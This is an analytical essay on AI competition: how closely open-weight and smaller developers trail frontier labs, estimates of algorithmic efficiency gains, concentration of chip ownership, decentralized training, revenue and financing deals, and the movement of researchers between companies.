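Most measured lags for open-weight models are between three and seven months, well below the 10 to 15 months the formula gives. R1 also fits the formula poorly. It had about a tenth of the compute of o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, yet caught up with it in 4.3 or 8.5 months, depending on the tests.

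Working backwards from the lag to the compute gap shows how large the discrepancy is. With g = 6 and h = 3, a lag of four months implies a compute gap of only 2.6 to one, and a lag of seven months implies 5.4 to one. Followers have therefore performed as if leaders had only about three to five times their compute. Distillation could explain much of the discrepancy. If it makes a follower's compute three times as effective, the formula gives a lag of five months. Public benchmarks also tend to make followers look closer than they are. The remaining possibility is that efficiency improves faster than sixfold a year.

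### How fast efficiency improves

The sixfold figure comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which also introduced the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. They put 179 models on a single scale of capability and assumed that a model's position depends on its training compute F in this way:

capability = k × ln F + b.

Here k is the benefit of extra compute and b is the quality of the methods and data. The estimate of k comes from comparing models of different sizes within each of three generations of Meta's Llama, since models in one generation share a training recipe. The average k was 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. A year of improvement in methods and data therefore had the same effect as multiplying compute by e^(0.297/0.168), or about six.

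That figure is very uncertain because k rests on only twelve models. The first two Llama generations give efficiency gains of fivefold and fourfold a year, while Llama 3.1 gives twentyfold, and the researchers could not explain the difference. The full range runs from no improvement to fiftyfold. The researchers excluded distilled models from the estimate, so it can be combined with a separate allowance for distillation without counting the same saving twice.

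Their numbers also give another estimate of the lag. Ten times more compute adds 0.168 × ln 10, or 0.39 points on their scale, and the best models improved by 0.55 points a year. A follower with equally good methods and a tenth of the compute would be 0.39/0.55 of a year behind, or a little over eight months, as long as both budgets grew at the leaders' pace. This estimate is closer to the measured lags than 15 months is, but still longer than most of them.

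Other estimates range widely. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three that agree on three- to fourfold a year, including Amodei's and an Epoch AI estimate of pretraining from 2012 to 2023. In December 2025 Scher, in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, argued that these were too low for anyone interested in how capabilities spread. Scher distinguished between progress at the frontier, where nobody has a stronger model to learn from, and catch-up, where distillation and knowing that something is possible both help. For each of several scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, Scher measured how fast the minimum training compute used to reach that score fell among models from 2023 to 2025. The median rate was sixteenfold a year, and a weighted average was almost sixtyfold.

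Rohin Shah, a Google DeepMind researcher who had worked on the Rosetta Stone paper, objected that the method was unreliable. The results for individual scores ranged from twofold to about 30,000-fold a year. Shah also noted that later models are more likely to have been trained towards benchmarks, and that reasoning models shift some of the compute from training to use. But Shah agreed that threefold was too low for catch-up. Scher expected twentyfold for the following year, with an 80% interval from two- to two-hundredfold.

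Shah also predicted that in September 2026 some model would score 65 on the index after training with around 3 × 10^23 FLOP. That would be a thirteenfold reduction from DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, which scored 65.9 in September 2025 after training with an estimated 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP. Testing this prediction fairly would require running the smaller models of 2026 on the 2025 version of the index.

In February 2026 Anson Ho, the lead author of the Rosetta Stone paper, reviewed the evidence in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. Ho's best guess was tenfold a year once post-training was included, with an 80% interval from two- to fiftyfold. The table shows what these estimates imply for a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute:

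| Efficiency gain per year | Source | Lag with a constant budget | Lag if the budget triples each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | Epoch AI's earlier estimate, pretraining only | 25 months | 13 months |
| 6× | Ho and colleagues | 15 months | 10 months |
| 10× | Ho's 2026 best guess | 12 months | 8 months |
| 16× | Scher's median | 10 months | 7 months |
| 60× | Scher's weighted average | 7 months | 5 months |

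Scher's rates already include distillation and training towards benchmarks, so it is unsurprising that they agree best with the measured lags. They describe how quickly a follower can copy an existing result, so they do not imply that the leaders can make their own frontier models sixty times more efficient in a year.

### Improvements that work best at large scale

All these calculations treat an efficiency gain as equally useful to everyone. But Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues found evidence in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) that some of the most important gains are much larger for developers with more compute.

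Researchers tried to explain an earlier estimate that language models had become 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They took a small modern model, removed or replaced one improvement at a time, and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach the same accuracy at predicting text. Most of the improvements each cut the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Together, the improvements they tested cut it by less than a factor of ten.

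Next they trained models of several sizes to see whether any gain grew with scale. The gain from the transformer did. This network design, which Google researchers introduced in 2017, underlies today's language models and replaced an older design called the LSTM. The transformer was about 8 times as efficient as the LSTM at a modest level of accuracy and 29 times as efficient at a higher one. Extending the trend to the size of 2023 training runs gave a factor of about 350. A better rule for dividing compute between model size and training data also became more valuable in large runs. These two changes accounted for 88% of the total gain, measured on a logarithmic scale.

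Gundlach and colleagues estimated that better methods helped small developers much less than large ones. For a training run of 10^16 FLOP, which is tiny by modern standards, better methods reduced the compute needed by a factor of only about 20 over the whole period, less than chips improved over ten years. For the largest models, the reduction was a factor in the thousands.

The effect on a close follower is smaller. In these experiments, the transformer's advantage grew about 2.6 times with each tenfold increase in compute. If the next big innovation behaved the same way, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute would get somewhat less than half of the leader's gain, and a university with a ten-thousandth of the compute would get about a fiftieth of the gain. Scale-dependent improvements therefore do more to exclude academics and hobbyists than to hold back a company like DeepSeek.

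They can also be hard to discover without large experiments. Josephson reports in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that the improvements that help most at scale need the most compute to find and test. An idea may look useless in a small trial and valuable in a large one, or the reverse. Davidson (2026) illustrates this in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* with invented numbers for a design that activates only part of a network at a time. The design might improve efficiency by 10% at 10^20 FLOP and fourfold at 10^25. A developer with only enough compute for the smaller test might reasonably abandon it.

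A serious weakness of this evidence is that Gundlach and colleagues experimented on models with at most 29 million weights, then extended their results to training runs about 100,000 times larger. They also did not test better data or reinforcement learning, and considered no innovations after 2023. Ho suspects that much recent progress came from better data, partly because capabilities rose in 2025 without much growth in training compute. Anthropic disclosed in December 2026 that it had trained most of that year's Claude models with fewer than 10^26 operations, which is consistent with this view. Better data may help small developers as much as large ones, if they can afford it.

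### Whether followers can overcome a tenfold deficit

In an April 2026 essay for Epoch AI, Ho concluded that a developer with a tenth of the leaders' compute probably could not compete at the frontier. Ho argued that each way of saving compute either helps the leaders too or reduces the compute needed by less than a factor of ten.

A follower might discover better methods. Scarce compute encourages developers to use it efficiently, and DeepSeek has produced several original techniques. A developer with small training runs can also take more risks, because a failed run wastes less compute. But the leaders can run more experiments, and well-funded companies such as Google and OpenAI developed the transformer and the first reasoning models.

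Copying the leaders' methods takes fewer resources than inventing them, but it takes time. After Google DeepMind released AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, a small academic team needed about seven months to build something similar. The team's system scored 80% on a standard measure, against AlphaFold 2's 90%. Even a follower that understood a new method on the day of its release would have to train a model, which might take three months. The leaders can also copy followers' published work. Distillation is the only one of Ho's three methods that clearly favors followers, and Ho doubts that it reduces the compute needed by as much as a factor of ten.

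The best evidence against this conclusion is how well followers have done. R1 came close to o1 with roughly a tenth of the compute. Open-weight models have since stayed within months of the frontier even though the gap in training compute has grown. A single breakthrough can also make up for a follower's entire compute deficit. Epoch AI estimates that early reasoning models were worth about ten times more training compute on some benchmarks, and the next idea of that size may not come from a rich developer. Ho accepts that such a breakthrough could let a follower compete at the frontier.

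These successes are much better evidence that followers can catch up than that they can overtake. To match a leader at the frontier with a tenth of its compute, a follower needs methods ten times as efficient. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, the follower's methods must be about 15 months ahead of the leader's. Even if it improves tenfold a year, they must be 12 months ahead. DeepSeek's methods were about six months behind when it released R1. Distillation cannot provide the required lead because it needs a stronger model to learn from.

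A follower that did find a tenfold improvement would also have to keep it secret long enough to benefit. Ho had heard that Anthropic reproduced OpenAI's reasoning method within about two weeks of its announcement. Patel and colleagues expected Western developers to almost immediately copy any improvement that DeepSeek published. DeepSeek's openness has helped other followers, but it also lets the leaders apply the same methods with far more compute.

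Ho's argument would no longer apply if the compute deficit shrank. Chinese developers could rent or smuggle more chips, or China could learn to make better ones. Ho thought the gap between American and Chinese AI was unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years, because export controls limit China's supply of chips and domestic production is hard to expand. That forecast can't be checked until 2028 at the earliest. Leaders may also pull further ahead by using their own models to speed up research, since the developer with the most compute can run the most AI researchers.

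## Who owns the compute, and who pays for it

Developers with less compute than the leaders would be less far behind if ownership of AI chips spread. Forecasters have suggested this would happen if rival chips ended Nvidia's dominance, people pooled computers in many places over the internet, or rich newcomers bought chips of their own. Rival chips, internet training and new entrants all appeared, but by the end of 2025 the largest owners held a bigger share of the world's AI compute than they had two years earlier. The leading developers changed over the same period, and customers kept paying those in the lead.

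### Owners and users of AI chips

Epoch AI counts AI chips in "H100-equivalents", each equal to the rated computing power of one Nvidia H100, a common AI chip. According to its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), Google held about 5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, roughly a quarter of the world total. Epoch AI calculated from the same data that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71%, up from 63% in early 2024.

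Chinese companies owned just over 5%, or about 1 million H100-equivalents. Each of the leading American owners had more, and the Chinese share had fallen over time. The estimate leaves out smuggled chips and computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. Epoch AI thinks smuggling may be significant but is unlikely to supply the millions of chips needed to close most of the gap.

Many owners rent their chips to other companies. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* credits rented chips to the cloud company that owns them, so OpenAI and Anthropic hardly appear as owners at all. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) covers the other side, with estimates of how much compute five leading developers used for research, training and serving customers:

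| Developer | Millions of H100-equivalents used, December 2025 (90% interval) | Main owners of the hardware |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 (1.25–2.19) | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 (1.01–2.55) | Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 (0.84–1.72) | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 (0.61–1.64) | Meta |
| xAI (now SpaceXAI) | 0.62 (0.55–0.70) | xAI |

These add up to about 6.1 million. Chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by then, of which perhaps 16 million were running, so the five developers used less than 40% of the working total. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) suggests that much of the rest went to systems that choose which advertisements and posts people see, smaller developers, open-weight models, and models for images, biology and robotics.

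The leading developers' share is likely to grow. OpenAI's compute roughly quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, while the world's stock tripled in 2025. If two developers hold 20% of the total and keep growing at those rates, their share after t years is

20% × (4/3)^t.

The share reaches 40% after about two and a half years and exceeds 80% after five. Epoch AI offered this only as an illustration. Well before the share reached 100%, the two companies would have to slow to the pace of world chip production or find a way to speed that production up.

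### Nvidia and its rivals

CUDA is the software that programmers use to run calculations on Nvidia's chips. Patel predicted in *How Nvidia's CUDA Monopoly In Machine Learning Is Breaking* (January 2023) that CUDA would stop being the default for machine learning and that Nvidia's protection from competitors would be permanently weakened.

A chip has to fetch numbers from memory before it can calculate with them, and fetching had become a bottleneck. In 2018, matrix multiplication accounted for 99.8% of the operations in a leading language model but only 61% of the running time. The other 0.2% took nearly 40% of the time because the chip spent most of that time moving numbers.

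Programmers can avoid some of these trips to memory by fusing operations. The chip then fetches the numbers once, performs several steps on them and stores only the final result. But writing fused operations in CUDA takes specialist skill, so PyTorch, the most popular toolkit for building models, kept adding ready-made ones until it had more than 2,000 operations. Engineers quickly tuned each one for Nvidia's chips, and a rival chipmaker that wanted to support PyTorch properly had to tune each one for its own chips.

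PyTorch 2.0 was meant to reduce that work. It breaks operations down into about 250 basic ones. A compiler, which translates programs into instructions for a chip, then cuts these to about 50 and determines which to fuse. On Nvidia's chips, the compiler uses Triton, a programming language from OpenAI that bypasses some of Nvidia's closed software. Patel reasoned that Nvidia's rivals would have far less code to write, and that developers could easily move models between chips and would then choose chips on price and performance. Seven months later, SemiAnalysis' *AMD AI Software Solved* repeated the forecast for AMD, an Nvidia competitor.

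Nvidia's finances show little sign of a weaker position. It reported data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion for the three months to October 2026, up 110% in a year. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of its products, was 74.8%. Patel had put the margin on its data-centre chips at about 75% in 2023. A company that had lost its protection from competitors would normally have to cut prices, which would lower its margin. But the margin is an imperfect test, because a chip shortage can keep prices high even when customers are free to switch.

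Market share gives Patel more support. Nvidia held about 70% of the AI chip market in May 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)* (2026), and analysts expected its share to fall. They projected that custom-chip servers would make up 27.8% of AI server shipments in 2026, the highest share since 2023. Shipments of custom chips were growing by 44.6% a year, against 16.1% for the general-purpose chips that Nvidia sells.

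The forecast was partly right, in that large customers did get alternatives to Nvidia, though mostly not through the route Patel described. Google's own TPU chips made up almost 4 million of its 5 million H100-equivalents, and Patel had noted in 2023 that Google built its models with its own toolkit rather than PyTorch. Anthropic now uses chips from Nvidia, Google and Amazon. TrendForce's *Anthropic Emerges as Broadcom’s Mega-Client; Margin Challenges Ahead* (2025) reported that Anthropic was also the customer behind a $10 billion order for custom chips from Broadcom. Broadcom's shipments of TPUs doubled to 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. In China, Huawei overtook Nvidia as the main source of AI compute in 2025, at least by rated speed, but that was because export controls had interrupted Nvidia's sales.

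More competition between chip designers made chip design slightly less concentrated, but it did little to spread compute because the main designers of custom chips already own most of it. Ownership of the chips meanwhile became more concentrated. These designers also depend on a single manufacturer, Taiwan's TSMC. According to Epoch AI, four or five customers provide about half of Nvidia's data-centre revenue.

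### Training over the internet

A more radical proposal is to do without big data centres. Thousands of people or small companies would each contribute a few chips and together train a model that none of them could afford alone.

The main obstacle is communication. In the simplest version, every machine holds a copy of the model and works on different examples. After each batch, the machines exchange the changes they want to make to the weights and apply the average. Chips in a data centre do this over very fast cables, but a typical home connection uploads only about 60 million bits a second. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) worked out what this would mean for a model like DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion weights. At 32 bits per weight, sending and receiving one set of changes would take

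2 × 671 billion × 32 / 60 million ≈ 716,000 seconds,

or about eight days. V3 needed roughly 235,000 such exchanges, so the run would last more than 5,000 years.

Researchers have found ways to train models with less communication between machines. With a method called DiLoCo, each machine can take up to 500 training steps before sharing its updates, and the resulting model is only slightly worse. The penalty grows with the number of groups of machines, however. Going from one group to eight is equivalent to dividing the compute by 1.5, and a simple extrapolation suggests that 10,000 groups would need six times as much compute as a single data centre to get the same result.

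Machines can also compress what they send. In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 72 billion weights, and participants exchanged their weight changes after every 30 steps. Each participant split its changes into blocks of 4,096 numbers and sent only the 64 largest from each block, using 2 bits for each value and 12 for its position. A block took 896 bits, about 146 times less than the 131,072 needed to send all 4,096 numbers at 32 bits each. Participants carried the unsent changes over to the next round, so most of that information was delayed rather than lost.

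Anyone with suitable hardware could join and earn rewards, which created a risk of cheating. A checking program tested samples of the submitted changes to see whether they improved the model's predictions. If a participant's changes helped more on random data than on the data the participant was supposed to use, the program penalised the participant, who had probably copied someone else's work.

The finished model scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, slightly above the 65.6% of Meta's Llama 2 with 70 billion weights. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, it scored 80.6%, below Llama 2's 84.3%. These results were impressive for a model trained over ordinary internet connections, but Llama 2 was almost three years old. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called the run a "meaningful win" but estimated that it used about 160 chips, while frontier models need tens or hundreds of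 thousands (Clark (2026), *ImportAI 449*). Each participant needed at least eight of Nvidia's B200 data-centre chips, so the chips did not come from home computers.

*Covenant-72B* describes the largest run of its kind up to March 2026. By the usual rule of six operations per weight per token, it took

6 × 72 billion × 1.1 trillion ≈ 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP.

The largest known training run of any kind, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP according to Epoch AI, roughly a thousand times as much. A run that did rely mostly on consumer graphics cards was smaller still. *Agora* (2026) reports that 330 contributors trained a model with 8.6 billion weights on 500 billion tokens in 40 days, at 63% of the efficiency of a data centre. By the same rule, that took about 2.6 × 10^22 FLOP, about 1/19,000 of Grok 4's compute.

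Internet training has nevertheless grown quickly from a tiny base. Epoch AI found that the largest internet runs had grown about twentyfold a year since 2020, while frontier runs had grown fivefold a year. If both rates continued, the gap would shrink by a factor of four each year, and a thousandfold gap would close in about five years. In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that it would take five and a half years.

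But the pace will be hard to keep up, because somebody has to supply the chips. Epoch AI looked at two precedents. Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, reached 2.43 × 10^18 operations a second at its peak. A hundred days at that speed would give about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, enough to train a model of GPT-4's generation. The Bitcoin network uses about $30 billion of equipment, and the same money spent on AI chips could support a training run of 3 × 10^27 FLOP. Bitcoin grew that large because it pays its participants, and a training network would need to offer a comparable reward.

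Epoch AI concluded that training models over the internet could technically work at frontier scale but was unlikely to gather enough compute this decade. It is too early to judge that forecast. The more hopeful claim, that internet training would let more people build models, is already true for models a few years behind the frontier.

### Buying a way in

The leaders' head start in data centres did not stop a company that could raise billions of dollars from catching up. Elon Musk's xAI started in 2023 and reached frontier-scale compute in about two years. According to Epoch AI, its Colossus 1 site in Memphis became the largest AI data centre in the world around September 2024, with 100,000 H100-equivalents, overtaking a Google site with 80,000. The site had doubled in size by February 2025, and xAI released its Grok 4 model later that year.

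xAI's compute did not bring it a lasting lead. At the end of 2025, Google and OpenAI had the top ECI scores, and xAI was probably fifth in compute. In 2026 it agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, the data centre that had made it well known, and part of its second site to a competitor, Anthropic, for up to $15 billion a year. It had not given up, since it was also planning a large expansion of the second site.

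Entry also became more expensive. The compute in the largest data centre has doubled about every seven months since Colossus 1 opened. The largest known site, which Amazon runs for Anthropic in Indiana, cost around $35 billion. It has about 700,000 H100-equivalents, seven times what Colossus 1 had when it became the largest. New entrants can still buy their way in, but only a few companies and governments have that much to spend.

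### Two forecasts that compute would stay out of reach

In 2020 Nur Ahmed and Muntasir Wahed warned of a "compute divide". They compared who published at major computer science conferences before and after deep learning took off in 2012. Large companies and elite universities had gained ground, and Ahmed and Wahed argued that other universities were falling behind partly because they lacked computing power.

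Ahmed and Wahed were right about the direction. The five largest owners' share of compute rose, and the cost of a frontier data centre grew far beyond any university's budget. Gundlach and colleagues' results point the same way, since better methods also helped large training runs more than small ones. However, these figures describe chips and efficiency, while Ahmed and Wahed measured who publishes research. The divide has also moved. Elite universities had an advantage in 2020, but for frontier models they are now at a disadvantage along with everyone else.

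The second forecast came from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. At an event in India in June 2023, an investor asked him whether a small team with about $10 million could build a serious foundation model, a large general-purpose model like the one behind ChatGPT. Altman replied that it was hopeless to compete with OpenAI at this, but that people should try anyway.

No team with $10 million in total is known to have built a frontier model from scratch, so Altman's forecast was right as an answer to the investor's question. DeepSeek spent far more than that in total, including on servers, although $10 million would have covered the chip time for V3's pretraining almost twice. People who took the forecast to mean that nobody could challenge OpenAI were wrong, because Anthropic did.

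### Whether customers kept paying

In a 2023 memo at Google, Sernau predicted that people would not pay for a restricted model when free ones of similar quality were available. Good free models appeared, but people still paid for restricted ones.

*An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) tracked revenue at the two largest sellers. OpenAI earned a reported $28 million in 2022. By August 2026 its annualised revenue, which projects recent sales over a full year, was more than $40 billion. Anthropic's went from $1 billion at the start of 2025 to $9 billion at the end, and reportedly reached $65 billion by the end of July 2026. When customers buy through a cloud service, Anthropic records the full price as revenue and OpenAI records only its own cut. This exaggerates Anthropic's lead, but Sernau's prediction was wrong either way.

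Other developers earned far less. The six leading Chinese companies together made about a tenth as much from AI, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. Every other specialised model developer earned less than $1 billion a year as of late 2025 or 2026, according to You and Bye. Vipra and Korinek's expectation of a natural monopoly at the top looks too strong so far, since two large sellers were growing fast and one had overtaken the other.

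The leaders earned this money even as prices fell. Epoch AI found that the price of a fixed level of performance fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level. To triple its revenue from a capability whose price has fallen ninefold, a developer must sell 27 times as much of it. Many customers also moved to newer models. You and Bye link the surge in 2026 to coding agents such as Claude Opus 4.5. A company that relies on an agent for valuable work may be willing to pay more for one that makes fewer mistakes, even if an agent as good as last year's is almost free.

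Sernau may have been closer to the truth about use than about revenue, since the leaders could have lost a large share of all use while keeping most of the revenue. Open-weight models, like DeepSeek-R1, tend to be much cheaper, so revenue understates their use. If they cost a tenth as much per token on average, they could produce just as much text for a tenth of the revenue. People who run them on their own machines pay the developer nothing and don't show up in its records. Epoch AI thought in May 2026 that demand for open-weight models might also be surging, and the leading developers used less than half of the world's compute, so others had compute to meet that demand.

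### How revenue buys the next round of compute

Revenue from better models can pay for the compute to build the next ones, but investors had to provide the initial money. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic's optimistic projection for 2025, as of December that year, was an operating loss of $5.2 billion on revenue of $4.5 billion. That implies spending of about $9.7 billion, more than half of which revenue would not cover.

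A year later, revenue from customers could cover much more of the compute costs. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Its annual rate of spending had risen about ninetyfold, to close to $40 billion, but was still well below its reported revenue. OpenAI expected to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, more than its annualised revenue in August, so it still depended on outside money.

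Developers can also use revenue they have not yet earned. In November 2025, when Anthropic's annualised revenue was less than $9 billion, it announced plans for $50 billion of computing infrastructure. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traced how others paid for the chips:

1. Anthropic agreed to lease more than a gigawatt of Google's TPU systems for five years.
2. A company created for the purpose arranged to borrow $34.5 billion from investors and buy the systems in stages.
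3. Anthropic's lease payments go towards the interest and repay the loans.
4. If Anthropic stops paying, investors can recover money from the equipment, and Broadcom has promised to cover most remaining losses on $30 billion of the debt.

Broadcom's promise made borrowing cheaper. Investors accepted 5.75% interest on $24 billion of the debt it covered but wanted 8.5% on the $4.5 billion it did not, a gap worth $660 million a year on $24 billion. The promise explains only part of that gap, because the covered lenders are also repaid first. Another $15.2 billion of loans paid for data centres under a similar arrangement, with Google as guarantor.

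Google and Broadcom took on this risk because they profit when more TPUs go into use. Amazon has a similar incentive. In April 2026 it agreed to invest $5 billion in Anthropic, and up to $20 billion more later, and Anthropic committed to spend over $100 billion on Amazon's computing services over ten years, according to Axios' *Anthropic bites back in the compute wars with Amazon partnership* (2026). A small developer without such a partner would have to pay higher interest, and might not find a lender.

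Everyone in these arrangements is counting on continued growth. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported that the five largest American owners' capital spending was on course to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. If AI revenue stalled, the owners would have to borrow more or build less, and the leaders' compute would grow more slowly. This slowdown would help followers only if their own funding held up better than the leaders'.

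### Why the lead changed hands

Compute alone did not determine which AI companies led. Meta owned about 10% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, or 2.3 million H100-equivalents, which was more than OpenAI rented. But Meta's models fell behind that year, and Muse Spark did not put the company back in the lead.

Part of the explanation is that in mid-2025 Meta used roughly half of its compute to choose posts and advertisements on its social networks. But at the end of the year its AI laboratory still had about a million H100-equivalents, which is within the margin of error of Anthropic's 1.19 million. Meta therefore got less out of a similar amount of compute, though it began to favor frontier AI only late in the year and may not have had time to benefit.

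Anthropic started in 2021, six years after OpenAI, and in both 2024 and 2025 its cloud computing bill was just over 40% of OpenAI's. Axios reported that in April 2026 OpenAI was still telling investors that its greater computing capacity gave it an advantage over Anthropic. That extra compute did not protect OpenAI's position. By the end of July Anthropic's reported revenue was higher than OpenAI's, and in December its Claude Fable 5.2 led Raschka's index.

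Compute still seems to matter in these cases. Anthropic was the third-largest user of compute among the leading developers, and at the end of 2025 it had more than all Chinese companies together are estimated to have owned. A developer seems to need roughly this much compute to lead, but among those that have it, methods, data and people can matter more than having the most compute. Because Anthropic rented its chips, mainly from Amazon and Google, its rise to the front didn't make ownership of compute any less concentrated.

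## Talent: did knowledge leave with the people?

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, which had passed OpenAI in reported revenue by mid-2026. Predictions about talent usually claim both that skilled researchers will spread across more organisations and that the leaders' secrets will get out. Either can happen without the other. A competitor can work out a developer's method from a few public hints even if no staff leave, and a senior researcher can move to a company with too few chips to use what that person knows. By December 2026 new methods were reaching other developers within months, but departing staff had created only one company that stayed among the leaders.

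### The claim that departures made secrecy pointless

In the text of his 2023 memo that Patel and Ahmad published, Sernau wrote that Google researchers were leaving for other companies "on a regular cadence", and that Google should assume those companies knew everything it knew. He added that OpenAI in particular had hired a steady flow of senior people from Google, and that secrecy was "a moot point" until Google stopped that flow.

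A researcher who leaves knows only what the company had learned by that date, but Sernau argued that regular departures can keep a competitor up to date. Google also kept the knowledge its researchers took with them, which it could not have done with chips. Their departure could help OpenAI catch up, but OpenAI needed ideas of its own to get ahead. Google was one of the two developers with the top ECI scores at the end of 2025, so losing people did not stop it from competing.

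### How methods reach competitors

Knowledge can spread when researchers change jobs, publish or talk informally, and when competitors reconstruct it from public hints. Someone who changes jobs knows which ideas failed as well as which worked. Epoch AI's *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026) points out that top researchers remember the results of expensive experiments that competitors have not run. Suppose a developer tests 20 ideas at $5 million each and two of them work. A competitor that hires someone who remembers which two can test only those, spending $10 million instead of $100 million.

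Publication reaches more people, but a published method may not suit another developer. Lambert visited several Chinese laboratories in spring 2026, soon after DeepSeek released its V4 model. In Shao's *Nathan Lambert Reflects on China's AI Labs*, he says that researchers elsewhere in China had tested DeepSeek's published techniques and found that some did not improve their own models. Each laboratory designs a model around its own chips, training data and intended use, so it has to repeat some of the experiments even when it has a full description of the method.

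Informal talk favors people who live near one another, and Epoch AI thinks it probably helps the well-funded laboratories around San Francisco most. Lambert said visa problems make it very hard for Chinese researchers to visit the United States, though Americans can easily travel to China.

A competitor can also reconstruct a method once it knows the method works. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, which other runners ran soon after the first did. Before a breakthrough, a laboratory has to decide whether to commit its best people and a large share of its chips to an uncertain idea. An announcement that the idea works removes much of that uncertainty, even without technical details.

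### How long AlphaFold 2 and o1 went unmatched

The academics who largely reproduced AlphaFold 2 in about seven months worked from an outline. They knew that Google DeepMind's system compared related protein sequences and which broad types of network it used, but they did not know its exact design or training methods. DeepMind published those on 15 July 2021, the same day the academics published their own system, RoseTTAFold. They had trained it for four weeks on 64 chips, which Epoch AI estimates took about half as much compute as training AlphaFold 2. RoseTTAFold's accuracy was ten points lower, and it is unclear how much of the difference came from the missing details and how much from the smaller training run.

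OpenAI's o1 is a better test of Sernau's claim, because the company was losing and hiring staff in a busy job market. Although OpenAI revealed little about how o1-preview worked, several developers released reasoning models within months, including DeepSeek 130 days later. Anthropic reportedly reproduced the method in about two weeks, but Ho's only source for this was word of mouth. He also noted that OpenAI had probably finished o1 some time before announcing it, which would make the real delay longer.

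No competitor had released a reasoning model when o1 appeared, though one should have been ready if departing staff had made secrecy pointless. Secrecy protected OpenAI up to the announcement and for a few months afterwards, at least against DeepSeek.

Ho's main objection is that knowledge also flows towards the developers with the most compute. Researchers have moved from OpenAI to the French company Mistral, but others have moved from smaller companies to larger ones, and many academics have left universities for industry. He also doubts that the effect is large enough to make up for a tenfold difference in compute. He cites an economics paper which found that a firm's market value rises by 2–3% when other firms working on similar technology raise their research spending by 10%. Ho acknowledges that market value is a poor substitute for model capability, but the figure suggests that the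 benefit is useful without being decisive.

The way the followers divide their compute supports his view. MiniMax and Z.ai use much more of it on experiments than on their final training runs. They would have little reason to experiment so much if they could simply copy finished methods from the leaders.

Sernau's claim about knowledge was therefore partly right. Secrets got out, often within months, and followers used them to catch up. But secrecy was still useful, because a delay of even a few months is valuable when the frontier moves quickly.

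### Companies that leavers founded

Anthropic is the clearest case of people leaving a leader and building another. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that in early November 2026 the company was preparing a stock market listing that could be the largest ever. But its founders' knowledge would not have been enough without chips from Amazon and Google.

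Other founders with similar experience have not matched it. Former Google DeepMind and Meta researchers started Mistral in 2023, but its Mistral Large 2 was well behind o1 in late 2024. Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, recruited researchers from several leading laboratories for xAI, which bought frontier-scale compute and later rented much of it to Anthropic. OpenAI's former chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, co-founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024, and its former chief technology officer, Mira Murati, started Thinking Machines Lab in 2025. In October 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI shared the top of the ECI.

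These companies differ in age, funding and aims, and some may still do better. But anyone who looked only at Anthropic would greatly overestimate what a group of experienced people who leave a leading AI company can usually achieve.

### Meta's hiring campaign

In 2025, Meta tried to hire top researchers from its competitors, reportedly offering some at OpenAI pay packages of $100 million. It had just released Llama 4, which disappointed. Lambert told Shao that many people blamed internal politics, with executives competing to show that their own contributions had raised the benchmark scores. If so, Meta's problem was partly how it organised its researchers, and new recruits alone might not solve it.

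Meta's models improved, and their gap behind OpenAI's best model shrank from about 11 ECI points in April 2025 to less than three a year later. The campaign may have contributed, but Meta also reorganised its AI work and gave its laboratory more of the company's compute. Even with all three changes, Meta did not take the lead.

### DeepSeek's home-trained staff

DeepSeek got close to the frontier without hiring many people from American companies. Zegart and Johnston's *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* traced the careers of more than 200 researchers named on the company's first five major papers. Nearly all had studied or trained in China, according to a related brief from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, and more than half had never left the country for school or work. Only 24% had any US ties, and 63% of those had spent just one year there. But they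 weren't beginners. The 31 leading contributors averaged more than 1,500 citations each.

In 2026 the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford, extended the study to seven papers and 356 authors. As in the original study, more than half had never held a position outside China. Most of those who had trained in the United States had gone home, and the length of their stay did not help predict whether they went back.

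This is consistent with Ho's claim that Chinese AI researchers who move to American institutions overwhelmingly remain there, because the DeepSeek studies began with people who had worked for a Chinese company. Suppose 1,000 researchers go to the United States, 900 stay, and a company in China hires 50 of the 100 who return. Everyone on its staff with American experience will have come back, even though 90% of the original group stayed. The DeepSeek figures show that a company can build a strong team mostly at home, but they are poor evidence of how many Chinese researchers leave the United States.

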